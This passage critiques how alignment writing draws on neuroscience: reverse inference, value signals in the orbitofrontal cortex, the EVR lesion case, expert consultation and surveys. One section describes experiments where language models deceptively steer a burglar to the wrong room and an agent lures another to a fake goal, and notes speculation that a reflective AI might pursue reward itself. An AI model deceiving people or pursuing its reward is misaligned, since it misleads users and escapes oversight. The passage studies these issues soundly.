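Reverse inference means concluding from activity in a brain region that a mental process associated with that region occurred. Suppose that several laboratories scan large numbers of people, agree on the analysis, and all find that fear activates a certain region. Bernard (2020), in *On Fallacies in Neuroscience*, imagines that the sound of a child laughing also activates it. Activity there could then result from either fear or the laughter, so it would not establish that a person is afraid.

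Bernard compares this with an argument about Francis Bacon. If Bacon wrote *Hamlet*, he was a great writer, but that he was a great writer doesn't show that he wrote *Hamlet*. Readers notice this mistake because they already know the conclusion is false, but they tend to miss the same mistake about the brain because the conclusion sounds plausible.

### Putting a number on reverse inference

Activity in a region is still evidence, and Bayes' rule shows how strong it is. As an illustration, suppose that a region is active in 80% of tasks that involve empathy and 40% of tasks that don't. Someone who thinks it equally likely that a task involves empathy or not, and then learns that the region was active, should calculate:

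P(empathy | active) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 0.67

The activity raises an even chance of empathy only to about two in three. If the chance had started at 10%, it would rise to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.36), or about 18%. But if the region were active in only 5% of other tasks, rather than 40%, an even chance would rise to 94%. The result depends heavily on how often the region responds to other things, which a study that tests only empathy can't show.

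In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), Russell Poldrack used a database of published experiments to estimate how likely a task is to involve language if it activates Broca's area, a frontal region known for its role in language. If the probability was 50% beforehand, activity in Broca's area raised it to only 69%.

### Do neurons represent value?

The best-supported result from the 70 teams that analysed the gambling scans was that the signal in the vmPFC fell as possible losses grew. Many researchers would infer from this that the region represents how much a gamble is worth, but Hayden and Niv argue in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021) that such correlations don't justify that conclusion for any part of the brain.

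Some neuroscientists use "value" to mean a thing's worth on a single scale that covers everything, so that an orange, an hour of free time and a sum of money each have a number. But a valuable option also attracts attention, prompts an action and makes the animal act more vigorously, so a neuron that responds to any of these will seem to respond to value.

A neuron might also respond only to which option is present. Hayden and Niv point out that experiments usually offer few options, so such a neuron's responses can match the options' values by chance. With three options, there are six possible orders from weakest to strongest response. One matches the order of value and another reverses it, so a third of neurons with random preferences would appear to track value, and the activity of half of these would fall as value rises. In the orbitofrontal cortex, the activity of some neurons does rise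 with value and that of others falls, while most show no relationship.

Many of the neurons also respond to an option's rank among the current alternatives. In a 1999 experiment, neurons in monkeys responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. The neurons may have been adjusting their limited range of firing rates to the rewards available. Hayden and Niv think a simpler explanation is that they were signalling a preference, which is the result of a comparison rather than the value that goes into it.

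People can also choose without giving every option a number. Someone looking for a flat can compare the rents, then the locations, and stop as soon as one flat is clearly better. Some people consistently prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no single scale can produce.

Reinforcement learning doesn't require such a scale either. In a design called actor-critic, one part (the critic) predicts how much reward a situation will bring. The errors in that prediction train another part (the actor), which picks the actions. Suppose four actions earn 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0, so that it always takes the third action. No other action earns more, but the weights don't show that the second action is better than the first or that the fourth is as good as the third.

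Hayden and Niv cite an experiment in which people behaved much like the actor. The participants learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of two others brought punishments less often. When they then had to choose between the worse of the rewarding options and the better of the punishing ones, they tended to choose the punishing one, apparently because it had been the better choice in its original pair.

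Neuroeconomists, who study how brains make economic choices, have substantial evidence that some neurons signal value. These neurons' responses change when an animal is full or has to work harder for a reward, as a value signal should. Small variations in firing often predict what the animal will choose, and some laboratories have found responses that stay fairly stable when the alternatives change. In *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020), Sébastien Ballesta and colleagues tested whether such activity affects choices by passing electrical current into the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys choosing between juices. A weak current biased the choices in the direction a value account predicted, and a stronger current made them more erratic.

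The stimulation experiments are good evidence that activity in this area influences choices. But the monkeys chose only between juices, so the experiments can't show that the neurons use a scale that also covers rest, safety or company. Hayden and Niv propose testing whether the signal adds up as value should. Neurons that represent value should respond to two separate offers of 0.1 ml of juice, shown together for the first time, much as they do to a single offer of 0.2 ml. In a second test, the response shouldn't change when researchers make an option more popular just by showing it more often. As of 2021, Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had tried the first test. They are right that correlation isn't enough, but their title is stronger than their evidence supports, and they accept that the brain can calculate values when it needs to.

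If they are right, shard theory is only slightly weakened. The actor-critic design is a form of reinforcement learning and uses the same prediction error as other forms, and a disposition that reward has strengthened is more like the actor's weights than a list of what each option is worth. The proposal to train AI models on recordings from regions that assign value would be weakened more. If those recordings reflect attention, the model will learn what draws people's attention. If they reflect preferences among the options on offer, the model can't learn from them how much a person cares about one thing compared with something that wasn't on offer.

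### The patient who took hours to decide

Brain damage seems to offer firmer evidence than a scan, because researchers can see what a person can no longer do once a region is damaged. One of the most influential cases is a man known as EVR, whom Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985. Surgeons had removed a large tumour along with parts of both frontal lobes, including much of the vmPFC. EVR still did very well on intelligence tests, but he lost his savings in a business venture with a disreputable partner, couldn't keep a job, and divorced twice. Choosing a restaurant could take him hours, because he would compare seating plans, menus and management.

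Damasio made the case famous in *Descartes' Error* (1994), a book for general readers that describes a patient called Elliot with much the same history. Damasio noticed that Elliot described the ruin of his life without sadness, and Elliot said that subjects that had once moved him no longer did. Damasio proposed that feelings in the body, learned from how earlier choices turned out, normally mark some options as bad before a person has thought them through. On this account, Elliot lacked these "somatic markers", so he had to reason about everything and could never finish.

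Much of the experimental support came from a gambling task that Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues introduced in 1994. Players draw cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card, but occasional large losses leave players down $250 on average after ten cards. The other two pay $50 a card but have smaller losses, so players gain $250 on average over ten cards. Healthy players gradually moved to the second pair, while patients with vmPFC damage kept drawing from the first. In a later study, healthy players, unlike the patients, began to sweat slightly before choosing a bad deck, apparently before they could say what was wrong with it.

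Critics have offered simpler explanations for both results. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked players more detailed questions and found that those who chose well could usually say which decks were better, so they may not have needed an unconscious signal from the body. In the original task, the bad decks start with several large wins and no losses, so players first learn to like them and must then change their minds. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards in 2005 so that the losses came early, patients with vmPFC damage did about as well as healthy people. The patients may have struggled with the original task because they had trouble abandoning a first impression, and doing that doesn't obviously require emotion.

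Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now leads Safe Superintelligence, described a similar patient in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He recalled reading about a man who had "a stroke or an accident" that destroyed his emotional processing. The man felt no emotion, but he was articulate and did well on tests. He needed hours to decide which socks to wear and made very bad financial decisions.

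Sutskever named neither the patient nor the source. If he was thinking of EVR, the story had changed in the retelling, since EVR's damage came from a tumour and its removal. More importantly, Sutskever's patient had lost all emotion, whereas Damasio says in *Descartes' Error* that patients like Elliot would still be frightened if someone screamed behind them, and that they mainly lose the emotion that comes from thinking about a situation. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expresses doubt that anyone could function with no emotion and objects that the damage may have harmed the man's thinking as well as his feelings.

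### What one patient can establish

A single case can refute a general claim, and EVR's case shows that a high score on intelligence tests doesn't guarantee sensible decisions in everyday life. He had been a successful accountant with a stable family before he became ill, so it is reasonable to attribute the change to the tumour and the operation.

It's much harder to show that he decided badly *because* he had lost his emotions. The case fits either of these accounts:

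- The damage took away his emotions, and without them he couldn't decide.
- The damage took away his emotions and, separately, harmed something else that he needed for deciding.

One could start to tell them apart by finding people who have lost the same emotions but still decide well, or who decide as badly as EVR with their emotions intact. Even then, it would be hard to say what the damaged region normally does, because the surgery probably also cut nerve fibres passing through it, as suction did in the monkeys. Bernard describes checking the papers behind a claim that certain neurons control a certain function, and finding only evidence that disrupting the neurons affected it. Disrupting neurons can affect a function they don't control, just as cutting a car's fuel line stops the car even though the fuel line doesn't steer it.

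A single patient also can't show how common an effect is. Doctors write up the patients who surprise them, and someone who had the same operation and went back to work as usual would probably never appear in a journal.

Sutskever brought up the case while discussing whether AI systems can get everything they need from pre-training, the stage at which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. He suggested that "maybe" the human value function, a person's running estimate of how well things are going, is "modulated by emotions in some important way that's hardcoded by evolution". The case does not support the claim that this influence is hardcoded. EVR became ill in his thirties, after decades of learning, so the surgeons could have removed something learned as easily as something inborn. The vmPFC is also part of the cortex, which Byrnes thinks contains nothing useful until it has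 learned.

Sutskever's technical advice doesn't depend on the patient. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something has gone wrong, and a program that can evaluate its position can likewise learn before the game ends. Anyone can test that on a computer. Sutskever added later in the interview that whatever one can do with a value function, one can also do without it, only more slowly.

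### The neuroscience behind self-other overlap

Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), at the company AE Studio, used findings about empathy to design a training method. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* describes training a model so that its internal activity is similar whether it is processing something about itself or about another person. They reason that the brains of unusually altruistic people respond to their own pain and to other people's in more similar ways, and that this similarity is weaker in people with psychopathic traits. They add that altruists lie less and psychopathic people deceive more, and infer that the degree of overlap may influence how honest someone is.

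*Extraordinary Altruists Exhibit Enhanced Self–Other Overlap in Neural Responses to Distress* (2018) compared 25 people who had donated a kidney to a stranger with 27 similar people who had not. The donors' neural responses to their own distress and to other people's overlapped more in the anterior insula, a part of the cortex folded beneath the surface at the side of the brain. *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress* (O'Connell, Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues, 2019) also reported greater similarity, but it reanalysed the 2018 data, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

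In a study by O'Connell and colleagues, donors and a comparison group watched a stranger receive painful pressure on a thumbnail, watched again after being asked to imagine how the stranger felt, and then received the pressure themselves. The researchers trained a program to tell painful trials from painless ones using a person's brain responses to their own pain, and tested it on the same person's responses to the stranger's pain. They also did this in reverse. If the program still works on the other kind of pain, the two patterns of brain activity must have something in common. In the right anterior insula and two other regions, the program worked better on the other kind of pain for donors than for the comparison group.

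After participants were asked to imagine the stranger's feelings, donors and non-donors no longer differed for pain, although they still differed for the fear that comes before it. O'Connell and colleagues take this to mean that both groups can share a stranger's pain and that donors do it more readily without a prompt. The groups also rated the stranger's pain almost the same, with averages of 4.1 for donors and 3.9 for non-donors. All the donors had given a kidney before the scan, so the operation might have changed how they respond to pain. The anterior insula also responds to many kinds of striking or emotional events, so activity there is weak evidence of empathy.

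The evidence on psychopathy is less direct. Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, scanned 121 male prisoners, 37 of whom had high psychopathy scores. The men looked at pictures of injuries to hands and feet and imagined them happening to themselves or to someone else. Those with high scores showed the usual brain responses when they imagined their own pain but not when they imagined someone else's. None of the men felt pain during the experiment, so it compared imagined pain in oneself with imagined pain in others, rather than felt pain with empathy. *Psychopathic traits modulate functional connectivity during pain perception and perspective-taking* reports that, in a large sample of female prisoners, psychopathy scores had no significant link to how strongly brain regions responded but were related to how activity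 in different regions varied together.

Neuroscientists also disagree about whether a person's own pain and the sight of someone else's share a pattern in the brain. In *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*, Krishnan, Woo and colleagues (2016) found one pattern that predicted how much pain people felt and another that predicted how much pain they thought others felt. Neither pattern predicted what the other did. The same region can therefore be active in both cases while different groups of neurons inside it produce the activity.

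Whether the brain uses the same resources for one's own pain and for other people's may depend on the person. About a quarter of people say that they feel pain themselves when they see someone else in pain. Li, Racey and colleagues (2025) recruited 40 such people and 25 others for *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary*, and gave them mild electric shocks or told them that the experimenter was getting one. The first group's scans made it harder to tell whether the pain was the participant's or the experimenter's. On questionnaires, people who feel others' pain report catching others' emotions more easily, but they aren't necessarily better at deliberately taking another person's point of view. Sharing someone's pain may therefore be different from understanding or helping them. In *Can the neural representation of physical pain predict empathy for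 pain*, Li, Racey and colleagues (2024) called the question of shared brain resources unresolved.

Carauleanu and colleagues also mention mirror neurons, but the neurons' role in empathy is still far from clear, according to an article in The Psychologist about a review of the research.

None of these brain studies measured lying. Carauleanu and colleagues take the link to honesty from separate research on altruists and on people with psychopathic traits. Joining correlations from different groups in this way is risky. Suppose that overlap and altruism have a correlation of 0.5, and so do altruism and honesty. The correlation between overlap and honesty could then be anywhere from −0.5 to 1, because:

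0.5 × 0.5 ± √((1 − 0.5²)(1 − 0.5²)) = 0.25 ± 0.75

More overlap could therefore correlate with *less* honesty even if both cited links were real and fairly strong. I expect a positive correlation between overlap and honesty, but nobody has shown one.

### What overlap training did in language models

The experiments with language models can be judged separately. In the main test, the model reads that it is in a house with a burglar called Bob. One room contains an expensive object that both want to steal, and another contains a cheap one. Bob asks where the expensive object is, and the model has to recommend a room. Carauleanu and colleagues count recommending the room with the cheap object as deception.

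For training they used pairs of sentences that differ only in who they are about. One says that "you" intend to steal an object and asks which room you would recommend to yourself, and the other says the same of Bob. The researchers ran both through the model, recorded the activity at one layer of the network, and adjusted the model to reduce the average squared difference:

loss = (1/n) × Σ (self activityᵢ − other activityᵢ)²

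Here n is the number of values recorded. If the two recorded values are 0.9 and 0.2 for the sentence about "you" and 0.5 and 0.4 for the sentence about Bob, the loss is (0.16 + 0.04) / 2, or 0.1.

The table shows how often each model gave the deceptive answer. "Treasure Hunt" and "Escape Room" are stories that the researchers didn't use in training.

| Model | Main test, before | With a request to be honest | Main test, after training | Treasure Hunt, before and after | Escape Room, before and after |
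|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 100%, 99.7% | 98.8%, 59.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 100%, 0% | 98.8%, 6.6% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 99.6%, 0% | 100%, 0.5% |

These are large effects, and the training did little harm to the models' general abilities. On a standard test of conversation, Mistral's score barely changed and the other two lost less than half a point out of ten. The models could still distinguish their own view from Bob's. When they and Bob had seen an object in different places, two of them always answered correctly when asked where Bob thought it was, and CalmeRys did so 95% of the time.

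The deception rate before training seems to depend on details of the set-up, though. The workshop abstract of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* reports that Mistral's rate fell from 95.2% to 15.9% after training. Mistral barely improved on Treasure Hunt, so the training doesn't always carry over to a new story.

It is less clear that the models became more honest. A model asked which room it would recommend to itself should name the one with the expensive object. Training it to treat Bob's question like its own could just teach it to give Bob the same answer, which is the honest one in this story. A story in which Bob wants the cheap object would be a good test. An honest model would send him to the cheap room, while one that had only learned to answer as if for itself would send him to the expensive one.

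The internal measurements are inconclusive. In Gemma, deception fell by about 90 percentage points, but the average difference between self and other activity in one type of layer stayed at 0.527. The researchers then looked at the other type, the attention layers, and found a drop from 11 to 7.67. It was sensible to look there because they had applied the training to those layers, but they chose them after the first measure showed no change.

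A second experiment used two simple agents moving around a virtual space. The blue agent knew which of two landmarks was the real goal, and earned a reward for luring the red agent to the fake one. For the "self" case, the researchers recorded the blue agent's internal activity when the red agent was out of sight. For the "other" case, they altered the blue agent's input so that the red agent seemed to be nearby. After they trained the blue agent to make its activity alike in both cases, it behaved much like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive. But an agent whose internal activity is the same whether or not the other agent is nearby may just be ignoring it, which would stop it from helping as well as deceiving.

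### Inspiration and evidence

Carauleanu and colleagues took an idea from neuroscience and tested it on language models, so their results don't depend much on whether the brain studies were small or whether mirror neurons have anything to do with empathy. If a larger study found no unusual overlap in kidney donors, every number in the table would stay the same. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) calls the method "primarily intuition-driven" and notes that it works only if researchers can correctly identify where a model represents itself and others. The second criticism is more serious because it applies however good the neuroscience is.

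The neuroscience would become evidence if someone used it to predict how the method will work in untested conditions, for example by arguing that overlap will keep a much more capable AI honest because it keeps altruists honest. That argument would need brain studies showing that overlap causes honesty in people, and good reason to think that similar activity in a language model has the same effect. Carauleanu and colleagues acknowledge that their text scenarios were simple, and propose testing the method on models trained to hide their intentions over long periods. The three models they used date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than the best current ones, so running that test on a recent model would give better evidence of the method's prospects than another brain-imaging study of kidney donors.

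## What consulting neuroscientists can settle

Someone who works on salt appetite in rats could have told Pope in a minute that the original experiment had no sprayer. Asking such a person is an obvious way for an alignment writer to catch mistakes. But there are three quite different things to ask a neuroscientist about a borrowed finding:

1. Does the writer report it correctly?
2. Do researchers in the field accept it?
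3. Does it support the writer's conclusion about AI?

A neuroscientist has the training to answer the first question by comparing the original paper with the writer's version. The second is harder because it concerns other people's opinions. Specialists hear many of these, but mostly from colleagues who work on similar problems and share their methods. The third depends on how programmers train AI systems and what those systems might later do, and a career in neuroscience teaches little about either. A neuroscientist can say that nobody has found a sensor that registers another person's welfare as the tongue registers salt, but whether programmers could build a substitute is a question about AI.

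Even for the first question, the expert has to come from the right part of the field. Jan objected in detail to Byrnes's account of the visual cortex but conceded on the cerebellum and the fruit fly. Dickinson's severe criticism of Byrnes's draft on salt and incentive learning deserved particular weight because Dickinson had helped run the experiments Byrnes was trying to explain. Approval from an expert on human language would have deserved much less weight.

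### How experts came to look at shard theory

In December 2022 the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan summarized shard theory in nine theses, the last of which was that the theory is a good model of how human values form. Chan didn't know enough neuroscience or psychology to vouch for this, and asked to hear from experts.

One detailed answer came from someone who had just finished an undergraduate degree in cognitive science. The graduate explained conditioning, the dopamine system, attention and emotion, then compared each of shard theory's theses with them, and concluded that the theory describes well the kind of learning in which a situation comes to trigger a response, but neglects conscious control. For example, someone who has learned to like juice may reach for a carton at work, then stop when they remember it belongs to a colleague. The graduate added that people probably get most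 of the ideas behind their long-term plans from what others tell or show them, not from their own rewards.

The first criticism is only partly fair, because shard theory does include planning. In Pope and Turner's story, the baby crawls to a pouch it can't see. The second is stronger. Shard theorists could reply that reward taught people to listen to others, but that doesn't explain why some advice changes someone's goals and other advice doesn't.

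A researcher who reported a 23-year career in computational cognitive neuroscience, mostly on the reward system, then commented that the essay's explanations matched their own understanding. This general approval seems to answer the first question favourably, but it doesn't mean that an expert has checked the details. The essay contains small errors. It says that a 2002 paper on attention reviewed the salience network, a set of brain regions that got that name only in 2007. It also calls Peter Milner, who helped discover that rats will work for electrical stimulation of the brain, a social scientist, but it was his colleague James Olds who had that background. Neither error affects the essay's conclusions, and nobody had asked the commenter to look for errors.

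The researcher then argued that shard theory is right about how artificial reinforcement-learning networks learn but importantly wrong about people, who also choose explicit goals through a separate process. This criticism is probably the most valuable part of the comment because it is close to the researcher's own subject, but it is one person's judgement, and the researcher offered no experiments to support it. The researcher also said that shards can't hide complex computations, such as predictions of outcomes, from one another, because these pass through consciousness. That claim is much less secure, since neuroscientists have several competing theories of consciousness. The graduate mostly agreed but wondered whether denial, or holding two contradictory beliefs, might be an exception.

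The rest of the comment concerned future AI. The researcher expected human-level systems to need explicit goals. A system able to reflect on what drives its rewards might work out what reward is and start pursuing it, contrary to Pope and Turner's claim that reward is not the optimization target. Knowing how the brain predicts reward may help someone think of this possibility, but it doesn't make them an authority on how likely it is.

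Another reader, who mentioned no credentials, found a problem that the researcher hadn't raised. Chan's sixth thesis was that values depend heavily on the order of an agent's experiences and relatively little on its architecture. The essay objected that a dog given a human's experiences would still end up with different values. The reader replied that Pope and Turner would expect this too, because a dog's brain differs in what it rewards and what it can learn, so the dog would go through different reinforcing events. Chan had illustrated the thesis with two kinds of artificial network trained on the same data in the same order, and the thesis became misleading when the graduate applied it to animals. The essay had therefore refuted a claim that appears in Chan's summary but not in the original theory. Anyone who consults an expert should send the original passage, because an expert who sees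 only a summary can't check it against the original.

### Where the schools stand on learning from scratch

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes says it is "surprisingly hard to tell" whether neuroscientists accept that the cortex learns from scratch, and he offers what he describes as a caricatured roundup of their views.

Byrnes thinks many researchers in the connectionist tradition, which models the mind as networks of simple units that learn, agree with him. One of them, Randall O'Reilly, endorsed in an interview the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes also expects agreement from people who contrast an old "lizard" brain with a newer one, such as Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George. He includes many researchers who build computer models of the cortex, striatum or cerebellum, because their models start untrained. The closest match he has found is *Beyond Evolutionary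 Psychology* (2017), in which George Ellis and Mark Solms divide the brain into hard-wired and soft-wired domains with a boundary much like his.

Besides the evolutionary psychologists, his opponents include Joshua Tenenbaum and others who model thought as a kind of probabilistic computer program. He also lists two papers from 2019, one by Anthony Zador and one by Blake Richards and 31 co-authors, because they discuss learning and innateness without considering that the cortex might differ radically from the brainstem.

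This helps identify whom to ask, but it is weak evidence of what they would answer. For most of these groups, Byrnes inferred a position from their other work. O'Reilly did address the question, but cited Morton and Johnson's 1991 paper on newborns, which Byrnes also cites, so their agreement partly reflects a shared source. A paper that doesn't mention a hypothesis isn't evidence that its authors reject it, and Byrnes thinks they more likely never considered it.

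Byrnes's main complaint is that neuroscientists rarely ask which parts of the brain learn from scratch, so they also don't ask what follows, such as what signal taught the cortex each useful thing it does. One older researcher told him that the question sounded too much like "nature versus nurture", which everyone had enjoyed debating in the 1990s and then got sick of. Byrnes asked for an up-to-date reference and got the title of a book about 25 years old, which he had already read.

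The field may have neglected a good question, as Byrnes believes, or researchers may have dropped it because it has no clear answer. Jan suggested that the older researcher meant the latter, because wiring and learning overlap. Jan also doubted that many neuroscientists would accept Byrnes's argument without objections, and said this made it controversial by definition. A writer who uses the claim can accurately say that some neuroscientists agree with it and others don't, and that nobody has counted how many hold each view.

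Byrnes also discussed his ideas for an hour and a half on the podcast Brain Inspired with its host, the neuroscientist Paul Middlebrooks (*BI 151 Steve Byrnes*, 2022). Byrnes said that 96% of the brain learns from scratch, a figure he has since lowered to more than 90%. Middlebrooks checked that he meant 96% by volume and moved on. Most of Middlebrooks's doubts were about AI. He had struggled with Bostrom's *Superintelligence* because so many sentences began with "if", and he thought the combined probability of so many conditions would quickly approach zero.

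Middlebrooks came closest to challenging the neuroscience when they discussed envy. Byrnes gave the example of envying a friend's trophy, and Middlebrooks pointed out that the trophy might please him if he had beaten the friend the last three times. Byrnes agreed, and said that adult envy mixes inborn drives with a lifetime of experience and culture, so the drives may not correspond to English words for emotions. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because nobody can yet say which feelings the inborn drives should produce. Middlebrooks never endorsed the 96% figure, because nobody asked him whether he believed it, though a listener might take the friendly tone as an endorsement.

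### Readers, critics, interviews and surveys

The easiest way to consult an expert is to send a draft to a friendly one. A friendly expert will often catch a wrong species or a misnamed brain area, but has usually agreed to read the draft because the project appealed to them. Marblestone, for example, writes in Asterisk that he agrees with Byrnes that the way the brain's steering system teaches its learning system is important for alignment. That answers the third question, but it doesn't show whether Marblestone checked Byrnes's account of any particular experiment.

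A writer could instead pay a specialist to make the best case against a decisive premise. The fee should be the same whatever the specialist concludes. Someone hired to find faults will find them in any argument, so the writer should ask which faults would overturn the premise and which would only change its wording. Two or three days of the specialist's time might be enough for one premise.

Interviewing many experts shows where they differ and why. Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, consulted more than 30 people for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Its acknowledgements name 25 people interviewed about neuroscience, including Zador and Richards, and eight from other fields. Carlsmith matched questions to specialisms, asking physicists, for example, about the minimum energy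 that a computation needs.

Open Philanthropy published notes on the conversations, with the experts' approval. The notes give each person's job and the date or period of the discussions. *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020* and *Discussions with Dr. Stephen Larson, 2019-2020* also state that the expert read a draft of the report, while *A conversation with Professor Konrad Kording, September 11, 2019* records a single interview. A reader who doubts Carlsmith's account of an expert's opinion can compare it with the notes the expert approved.

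The notes record a disagreement about electrical synapses, channels through which ions flow directly between some neurons. Barak Pearlmutter thought these would be easy to model because they are roughly linear and have no time delays. Larson thought they could contribute to nearly chaotic behaviour in a network, which would take a lot of computation to model. Chris Eliasmith suggested treating them as connections that update at every time step. With millisecond steps, each would update 1,000 times a second, compared with about once a second for an ordinary chemical synapse. Electrical synapses would then account for most of the computation unless they were at least 1,000 times rarer than chemical ones.

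Carlsmith guessed that they would add little, mainly because experts seemed to regard them as minor. He states this reason, so readers can see how weak it is. The guess may be right, but a field can also overlook something important, as Byrnes says has happened with learning from scratch.

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second were more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and that there was less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹. Those figures differ by a factor of a million, and Carlsmith says neuroscientists have no consensus. Carlsmith also says the experts consulted weren't a representative sample. Who took part depended partly on other experts' recommendations and on links to Carlsmith's professional circle, which probably favoured people sympathetic to lower estimates. Six neuroscientists who read a later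 draft remain unnamed, so readers can't tell what they objected to.

### Asking a whole field

None of these methods can show how common an opinion is. For that one needs a survey, and a recent one on memory shows how much and how little it can reveal. In 2016 some leading researchers wrote that there was "a clear consensus" that the brain stores memories in specific groups of synapses. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, checked this by asking 312 neuroscientists. They invited two groups:

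| | Specialists in the physical basis of memory | People with abstracts at a computational neuroscience conference |
|---|---|---|
| Working email addresses | 273 | 3,830 |
| Responses | 33 (12.1%) | 279 (7.3%) |
| Finished the survey | 25 | 205 |
| Payment for finishing | $75 | $20 |

The survey had 28 questions and took about 20 minutes. The researchers initially offered a small group no payment, and that group responded at a substantially lower rate, so they then offered payment to everyone. The payments totaled just under $6,000 if everyone who finished accepted.

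Of those who answered, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist primarily of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and in their strengths, rather than in molecular details. This is a clear majority but hardly a consensus, and some who agreed added comments such as "wild speculation". Only 45.6% agreed that one could in principle read a specific memory from a complete snapshot of a brain's structure, while 32.1% disagreed. The two statements sound alike, so a writer could report strong or weak support for much the same idea by choosing which one to cite.

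Averages can also mislead. The researchers asked how likely it was that a brain preserved with an existing chemical method would retain enough information to decode at least some memories. The median answer was 41%, but answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so relatively few people held the moderate opinion that the median suggests. The specialists' median was 30% and the conference group's was 50%, but with so few specialists the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10).

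Respondents also predicted how likely other neuroscientists would think decoding was, and their predictions closely followed their own answers (a correlation of 0.76). They were all predicting the opinions of much the same community, so many of them must have been wrong. The researchers in the 70-team study also misjudged what their colleagues would report, forecasting far too many positive results. An expert's impression of what the field accepts is therefore a poor substitute for surveying its members.

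The low response rate is the biggest weakness. Only about 7.6% of the people with working addresses replied. If just half of the others would have agreed with the statement about connections, the true figure for everyone invited would be:

0.076 × 70.5% + 0.924 × 50% ≈ 52%

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues reduced this risk by telling potential participants only that the survey was about the neuroscience of memory, so people couldn't easily decide whether to take part based on their views about preserved brains. One of the three, Kendziorra, works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an obvious interest in brain preservation, but the team published the full questionnaire, so readers can judge whether the wording favoured one answer.

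| Method | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly reader | Catching errors of reporting | Sympathy with the writer's project |
| Paid critic | Making the case against one premise | May exaggerate small faults |
| Interviews with published notes | Showing why experts disagree | The interviewer picks the experts |
| Survey | Showing how opinion divides | Most people don't reply |

### When experts agree for the wrong reasons

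Asking more people helps less if they all learned from the same teachers or read the same papers. Suppose that the errors in any two experts' judgements have a correlation of ρ. Then n experts are worth only this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.3, 30 experts are equivalent to 30 / 9.7, or about three, independent experts. Three hundred would be equivalent to only slightly more, 3.3. Adding a few people from another tradition, such as evolutionary psychologists for a claim about learning from scratch, would be far more useful, even if the writer expects to disagree with them.

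Few people know both neuroscience and AI safety. Marblestone advised Open Philanthropy, read Carlsmith's draft, co-wrote *NeuroAI for AI Safety* and later praised Byrnes's posts in a magazine. None of this is improper, but a writer who cites all four as signs that neuroscientists take an idea seriously may be counting the same neuroscientist several times.

Experts also make ordinary mistakes in reasoning. In *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?*, Dingledine (2018) gave classic puzzles to about 70 faculty members, postdocs, graduate students and technicians in basic science departments at Emory University's medical school, and 44 replied. One puzzle described a large hospital with about 45 births a day and a small one with about 15, and asked which had more days on which over 60% of the babies were boys. Small samples vary more, so the small hospital should have about twice as many such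 days. Only 18 of the 44 chose the small hospital. Readers of small brain-imaging or animal studies need to understand this effect of sample size.

In another puzzle, Dingledine described an orderly, unsociable man called Chris and asked which field he probably worked in. Two-thirds of the scientists thought he was more likely to work in library science than in business administration, which employs 64 times as many people. They judged by how well Chris fitted their picture of a librarian and neglected how few librarians there are. A neuroscientist who infers empathy from activity in the anterior insula can make the same mistake.

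The participants were volunteers from one university, and they were solving puzzles on paper, not doing research. Scientists may do better with data from their own field. Dingledine also had to discard one of the five questions because its wording seemed ambiguous, and other surveys of experts could have the same problem. Still, the results are a good reason to ask experts for their evidence as well as their answers.

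Dingledine recommends a "premortem", in which people imagine that a project has already failed and explain why. This would work well in an interview. "Is it true that the cortex learns from scratch?" can be answered with a yes or a no. An interviewer could instead ask, "Suppose that in ten years everyone agrees this was wrong. What did they find?" The expert would then have to name a possible observation, and someone could check whether researchers have already made it.

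### What to ask and what to publish

The questions should be narrow enough that two experts who give different answers really disagree. "Does the cortex learn from scratch?" is too broad, because Byrnes and Jan could agree on every experiment and still differ over whether to call the effect of retinal waves learning. A better question is whether any output of a mouse's visual cortex helps the animal before spontaneous activity or light has changed its connections. Experts could then say how confident they are, which experiment persuaded them, and which respected colleague would disagree. Asking about colleagues is an easy way to find dissenters outside the writer's own circle.

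The three questions from the start of this section need separate answers. An expert may well think that a writer describes the dopamine recordings correctly, that most of the field accepts them, and that they have no bearing on how to train an AI. If the writer then thanks the expert for "helpful comments", readers will probably assume the expert approved of the writer's answers to all three questions.

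When a premise is decisive, the writer should publish the exact questions, how they chose the experts, how many declined, and what anyone was paid. Each expert should approve the summary of their own answers, as Carlsmith's experts did, and should be free to answer anonymously, since a junior researcher may not want to contradict a famous one in public. In a Delphi exercise, experts can see one another's anonymous reasons and revise their answers. The writer should also list the objections they rejected. Otherwise readers see only the criticisms that led to changes, and can't tell whether the neuroscientists approved of the draft or disliked it.

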